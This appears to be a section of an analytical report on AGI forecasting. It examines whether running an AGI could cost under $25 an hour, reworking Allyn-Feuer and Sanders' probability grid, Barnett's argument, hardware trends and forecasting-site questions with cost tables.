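Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast running cost directly. They break the path to affordable AGI by 2043 into ten steps, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones succeed, and multiply the probabilities. They give getting running costs below $25 an hour a 16 percent chance, the lowest of the ten.

On a high estimate of the brain's computation, running an AGI on 2023 chips would have cost around $1 million an hour. That cost has to fall by a factor of about 100,000, through better chips, an AGI that needs less computation, or both.

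They extrapolated chip progress from Nvidia's products. An H100 system did 3.2 times as much work as the A100 system of three years earlier and cost 1.5 times as much, so work per dollar rose 2.1-fold, or about 27 percent a year. Fifteen years at that rate would bring a 38-fold gain and leave five years to build the chips in quantity. They expected progress to slow, partly because some of the H100's gain came from a 40 percent faster clock, which they doubted manufacturers could repeat. More specialised designs might offset the slowdown, so they gave most of the probability to gains of 10 and 100 times.

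One forecast presents good arguments for both high and low estimates of the computation an AGI needs. Early versions of a technology tend to be inefficient, and engineers still struggle to match muscles or photosynthesis. But a few thousand transistors can do arithmetic that occupies billions of neurons in a person, and an AGI can learn from words instead of raw sensation. Because these arguments don't settle the question, the forecast gives equal odds to ten levels of computation, each ten times the one before.

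The table shows the hourly running cost of each combination, starting from their 2023 figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s for one dollar an hour.

| FLOP/s needed (10% per level) | Chips no better (2%) | 10 times better (50%) | 100 times (40%) | 1,000 times (6%) | 10,000 times (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ or less | $25 | $2.50 | $0.25 | 3 cents | Under 1 cent |
| 10¹⁷ | $250 | $25 | $2.50 | $0.25 | 3 cents |
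| 10¹⁸ | $2,500 | $250 | $25 | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| 10¹⁹ | $25,000 | $2,500 | $250 | $25 | $2.50 |
| 10²⁰ | $250,000 | $25,000 | $2,500 | $250 | $25 |
| 10²¹ to 10²⁵ (five levels) | $2.5 million or more | $250,000 or more | $25,000 or more | $2,500 or more | $250 or more |

Each cell's probability is its row's times its column's. An AGI that needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on chips 100 times better has a probability of 0.10 × 0.40, or 4 percent. Adding up the cells clearly below $25, row by row, gives

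9.8 + 4.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 15.6 percent

which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders round to 16.

Five cells are at exactly $25 and together hold another 10 percent. Counting them as successes raises the total to 25.6 percent. Whether they count depends on the wording, because $25 is no more than a $25 wage but is not "below $25". Counting half of each seems fairest, since each cell stands for a range of costs, some above $25 and some below, and that gives 20.6 percent. The published 16 percent is therefore at the low end of what the same inputs can support.

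### Moving the centre of the range

The ten levels are centred on about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The earlier comparison with brain estimates showed that the case for such a high figure is weak. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Rerunning the grid with the range centred on 10¹⁵ means keeping the ten equally likely steps and all the chip probabilities, but letting the levels run from 3 × 10¹⁰ to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Six of the ten levels then cost less than $25 an hour even if chips don't improve at all. A tenfold improvement makes it seven, and each further factor of ten adds one more:

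0.02 × 60 + 0.50 × 70 + 0.40 × 80 + 0.06 × 90 + 0.02 × 100 = 75.6 percent

(The lowest levels are absurd, because a phone does more than 3 × 10¹⁰ operations a second. This doesn't affect the result. Replacing them with anything up to 10¹⁵ would leave them just as affordable.)

| Centre of the range, FLOP/s | Chance of running costs within $25 an hour |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁰, as in the original | 21% |
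| 10¹⁹ | 36% |
| 10¹⁷ | 56% |
| 10¹⁵ | 76% |

Changing the centre by a factor of ten changes the result by ten percentage points. In the last row, the chips of 2023 would already give 60 percent, and 15 years of expected progress in chips adds only 16 points. Moving the centre from its original value to the one in that row adds 55 points. Most of the disagreement about affordability therefore comes from different estimates of how much computation an AGI needs.

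The change has less effect on the full forecast. Replacing 16 percent with 76 raises the product of the ten steps from 0.4 percent to only 1.9 percent. An AGI that needs so little computation would also need far fewer factories, a step to which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assign a separate 46 percent probability. Treating that step as certain raises the total to 4.1 percent. Also removing their 60 percent for cheap robots, since purely cognitive work doesn't require them, raises it to 6.8 percent. The rest of their pessimism comes from algorithms, training methods, regulation, war and other disruptions.

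The forecast counts part of the doubt about running cost twice, because the first step overlaps with it. That step, to which they give 60 percent, is that somebody invents the necessary algorithms. When Christiano asked what the figure covered, they answered that the algorithms must be able to learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation. For an AGI, needing 10²³ FLOP/s, at $250 million an hour on 2023 chips, could hardly count as realistic. If the first step has succeeded, then, the three highest levels in the grid should mostly drop out. Removing them and spreading their probability over the other seven raises the 15.6 percent to 22.3 percent.

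### The assumptions and the costs of 2026

Chips have so far delivered less computation per dollar than the forecast assumed. At the median on-demand rent of late 2026, one dollar an hour buys about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s on an H100, roughly a third less than the 4 × 10¹⁴ assumed for 2023. Growth of 27 percent a year would have raised the 2023 figure to about 9 × 10¹⁴ by then. Part of the shortfall comes from comparing a median rent with the large-buyer price used in the forecast. But improvement needs to speed up soon if chips are to become even ten times cheaper to use by the late 2030s.

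The price of electricity limits the right-hand side of the grid. At 10 cents an hour for every 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s, a dollar an hour buys the power for 10¹⁶, only 25 times the computation that a dollar could rent under the 2023 assumption. Even if chips were free, making computation 100 times cheaper would require a fourfold gain in energy efficiency. Making it 10,000 times cheaper would require a 400-fold gain, which is more than the 207-fold improvement Ho and colleagues think is still possible for conventional chips. The last column has only 2 percent of the probability, so removing it would change the forecast little.

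The evidence on computation points the other way. A company can't keep spending more on chips than it charges, so the price of an AI system's work roughly limits how much hardware it can use. GPT-6 Astra solved two open Erdős problems at about $15 an hour, which is enough to rent fewer than four H100s, or about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is less than half the lowest level in the grid. GPT-5's two-hour software tasks cost $120 per hour of human work, which corresponds to about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

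Neither system is an AGI. Astra failed on almost all the other problems, and the GPT-5 figure is for tasks it completes only half the time. An AGI able to do the remaining work might need far more computation, and some prices may be below cost. Still, if an hour of skilled thinking normally required 10²⁰ FLOP/s, Astra would be doing it with a few thousandths of one percent of the necessary hardware, and GPT-5 with a few hundredths of one percent. It seems more likely that the centre of the range is too high.

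The computation an AGI needs is also unknown but fixed in the grid. If it fell roughly as fast as the benchmark costs that Gundlach and colleagues tracked, a system would move up a row every year or two.

### Barnett's argument and systems that reason at length

Matthew Barnett, who had built a forecast of his own from training computation, argued in 2023 that running cost was unlikely to be prohibitive. He started from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which already cost about as much as a human wage or less, and gave several reasons to expect a lower figure:

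- Much of the economy needs no robots, so the right comparison may be the cerebral cortex alone. It has 14 to 16 billion neurons, about a fifth of the brain's total.
- Evolution had strong reasons not to delay adulthood, so the brain may be larger than necessary for the amount it learns. A model trained for longer could be 2 to 10 times smaller.
- Under the usual rules for training language models, the cost of running a model grows at about half the rate of the cost of training it, measured in orders of magnitude.
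- Engineers probably have more ways than evolution had to make a finished system cheaper.

The first two reasons together would cut 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to between 2 × 10¹³ and 10¹⁴, which would cost 8 to 39 cents an hour at 2026 rental prices. The reduction for the cortex is probably too large because it is based on synapses being spread evenly over neurons. Most neurons outside the cortex are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a few inputs each, so the cortex has well over a fifth of the connections.

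A related argument needs no brain estimate at all. Training takes so much more computation than use that the chips which trained a model can afterwards run a great many copies of it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 10⁷ seconds, about four months. The chips must deliver 3 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP/s, the work of 3,000 H100s. Under standard assumptions about training data, such a model has about 470 billion parameters and needs 7 × 10¹¹ operations per token. The same chips can then produce

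3 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (7 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.2 million tokens a second

The 3,000 chips can run 424,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each, which is somewhat faster than a person reads. Renting the chips costs $11,760 an hour, or less than 3 cents an hour per copy.

That counts copies, but the total work done also depends on how much each copy does. Many recent systems write long private reasoning before they answer, or make many attempts and keep the best. The larger o3 run on ARC-AGI-1 used 1,024 samples per puzzle. If a system has to write a thousand tokens for every token in the example, the 424,000 copies do the work of 424 people. The last column of the table includes this adjustment.

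| Training operations | Copies the training chips can run | Cost per copy, per hour | Cost with 1,000 times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 424,000 | 2.8 cents | $28 |
| 3 × 10²⁷ | 4.2 million | 28 cents | $277 |
| 3 × 10²⁹ | 42 million | $2.77 | $2,770 |
| 3 × 10³³ | 4.2 billion | $277 | $277,000 |

The third column supports Barnett's point about growth. From the first row to the second, the cost of training rises a hundredfold, but the cost of running the model rises only tenfold. However, his rule gives the cost per token and doesn't limit how many tokens a task takes. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations reaches $25 an hour when it uses about 900 times as many tokens as in the example, while one trained with a hundred times the computation reaches it at about 90 times as many.

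If the hardware ran at 5 percent of its peak speed instead of the 25 percent assumed here, every cost in the table would be five times as high.

Barnett's conclusion holds up well for systems that answer directly or reason for a moderate length. If a system reaches human level only by reasoning at enormous length, the large number of copies is weak evidence about whether it would be affordable. However, the fall in ARC-AGI-1 prices after o3 suggests that such a system might not stay expensive for long.

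### A separate branch for new hardware

The grid and Barnett's argument both assume that some amount of conventional computation is enough. To allow for the possibility that it isn't, a forecaster also has to estimate the chance that AGI needs new hardware and the chance that the hardware arrives in time.

The inputs in this example are invented. Suppose that affordable AGI by 2035 has a 60 percent chance if conventional chips are good enough, and a 5 percent chance if they aren't. With a weight w on the second case,

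chance by 2035 = (1 − w) × 60% + w × 5%

If the belief that new hardware is necessary gets a weight of 10 percent, the forecast for affordable AGI by 2035 is 54 + 0.5 = 54.5 percent. A weight of 30 percent gives 42 + 1.5 = 43.5 percent. Each additional 10 points of weight therefore lowers the forecast by 5.5 points. At a weight of 50 percent, the forecast would still be about one in three.

The 5 percent depends on which hardware is missing. By the rough dates given earlier, a digital neuromorphic chip could be in production by 2030, but a new kind of device would probably take until 2038 or later. The last column of the table therefore uses 30 percent, also an invented figure, for hardware that ordinary factories could make.

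| Weight on the new-hardware branch | Slow hardware (5% by 2035) | Fast hardware (30% by 2035) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 54.5% | 57% |
| 30% | 43.5% | 51% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 45% |

Which column applies depends partly on the reason for the doubt. Digital neuromorphic chips might satisfy someone who thinks GPUs waste too much energy on moving data, but not someone who rejects digital computation altogether.

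The 60 percent also has to be conditional on conventional chips being good enough. A forecaster who lowers it because of doubts about the hardware, and then adds the hardware branch, counts those doubts twice.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider new hardware separately, but only as a fallback. They put the chance of it leading to AGI by 2043 below 1 percent and leave it out of their grid. Their algorithm step allows for the possibility that AI never works on conventional chips, but they don't say how much of the step's 40 percent chance of failure comes from that possibility.

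### A price penalty on early systems

The 2017 blog post *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines*, by Bayesian Investor, is one of the few forecasts to price early systems. It converts estimates of the brain's computing power, from 10¹⁶ to 10²² FLOP/s, into costs of $1,000 to $1 billion an hour in 2015 dollars. Bayesian Investor thought that a few large organisations, such as the American or Chinese military, might pay nearly $100 million an hour if they could be sure of the result, but expected buyers to wait until the price fell to between $100,000 and $1 million an hour.

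In the worst case, the price has to fall by four orders of magnitude, from $1 billion to $100,000. The slowest trend the blogger considered takes 12 years per order of magnitude, so the price would not fall that far until 2063. With middle values of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and $500,000 an hour, the hardware was already affordable in 2017. The blogger did not conclude that AGI was imminent, because training an AGI takes much more computation than running one, and developers would probably have to train many times before they succeeded.

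Prices have since fallen faster than the post predicted. At 2026 H100 rental prices, the same range costs $39 to $39 million an hour, about 1/25 of the 2015 cost without adjusting for inflation. The post's central trend, a tenfold drop per decade, would have reduced it to about 1/13. The post was further off in predicting that chips would reach the Landauer limit and stop getting denser around 2021 or 2022.

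How long an early system stays unaffordable depends on its first price and on how fast that price falls:

years to reach $25 = log(first price ÷ $25) ÷ log(yearly factor)

The table uses three of the trends described earlier: the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score (at the slower end of its range), the price per token at equal ability, and the price of chips alone.

| First price per hour | Cost falls 5-fold a year | Cost falls 40% a year | Cost falls 30% a year |
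|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 1.4 years | 4.5 years | 6.5 years |
| $2,500 | 2.9 years | 9 years | 13 years |
| $25,000 | 4.3 years | 14 years | 19 years |
| $500,000 | 6.2 years | 19 years | 28 years |

A thousandfold penalty could therefore mean a wait of four years if software keeps improving as it has on benchmarks, or nineteen if only chips improve. A forecaster who expects the shorter wait can treat even a very expensive first AGI as a delay of a few years. The longer wait would create intense pressure for other hardware.

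### What forecasters have said about the hardware

Few people have answered direct questions about AGI's hardware, and most groups of respondents are small. On the forecasting website Metaculus, Anthony posted the question *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability*. In a copy of the page from about September 2024, the median of 122 forecasters was 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and half of the probability lay between 6.8 × 10¹⁴ and 4.3 × 10¹⁹. At 2026 rents, the median would cost $627 an hour, and the low and high ends of that range would cost $2.67 and $169,000. The forecasters gave a 7 percent chance to less than 10¹² FLOP/s and a 5 percent chance to more than 10²⁶.

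Interpolating between the lower quartile and the median gives about a 35 percent chance that the 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s available for $25 an hour would be enough. On this group's view, an AGI would therefore probably be too expensive on today's chips. The median of 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is close to the 10¹⁷ row of the recentred grid, which gives a 56 percent chance once chips have improved.

The same page lists a forecast of $18,700 for the first hour of an emulated human brain's experience. That is about 750 times the $25 line and implies a large extra cost for early systems. But it concerns copying a brain, and another forecast on the page gives only a 2 percent chance that brain emulation will be the first route to human-level digital intelligence.

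*Will an AGI be trained on cheap, accessible hardware before 2040?* (Haiku, 2025) is a Metaculus question about training. In a copy from about November 2025, the forecast was 5 percent, with only 13 forecasters. Most views would imply a low forecast, because a model that took a huge data centre to train may still be cheap to run. The forecast also combines doubt that AGI will exist by 2040 with doubt that its training will be cheap.

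The question closest to the subject is *Will the first AI Superintelligence be installed on a classical computer*, a play-money market on the betting site Manifold. An undated copy of the market appears to show only 19 traders.

| Hardware of the first superintelligence | Market's probability |
|---|---|
| Classical computer, including GPUs | 70% |
| Other, including neuromorphic, DNA and hybrid machines | 15% |
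| Quantum computer | 13% |
| Superintelligence very unlikely or impossible | 1.4% |

The 28 percent for quantum and other machines is hard to interpret. A commenter pointed out that any classical machine with some quantum help would count as a hybrid, and hybrids fall under "other". Another commenter, writing when the share for quantum computers stood at 34 percent, complained that they are not general-purpose machines, so the price has moved a lot on very little trading. The market also doesn't distinguish hardware that superintelligence needs from hardware its builders prefer. Someone who believes only that neuromorphic chips would bring savings could bet on them as readily as someone who thinks GPUs can't produce superintelligence.

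The larger forecasts of 2026 use measures of performance. FRI's June survey defined AGI by how well it does in mainly non-physical occupations compared with top professionals. The AI Futures Project's April update relies partly on growth in the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Neither measure refers to the kind of chip. A panellist who believes AGI needs new hardware can therefore express that belief only by giving a later date, and readers of the median can't distinguish it from doubts about algorithms, money or regulation.
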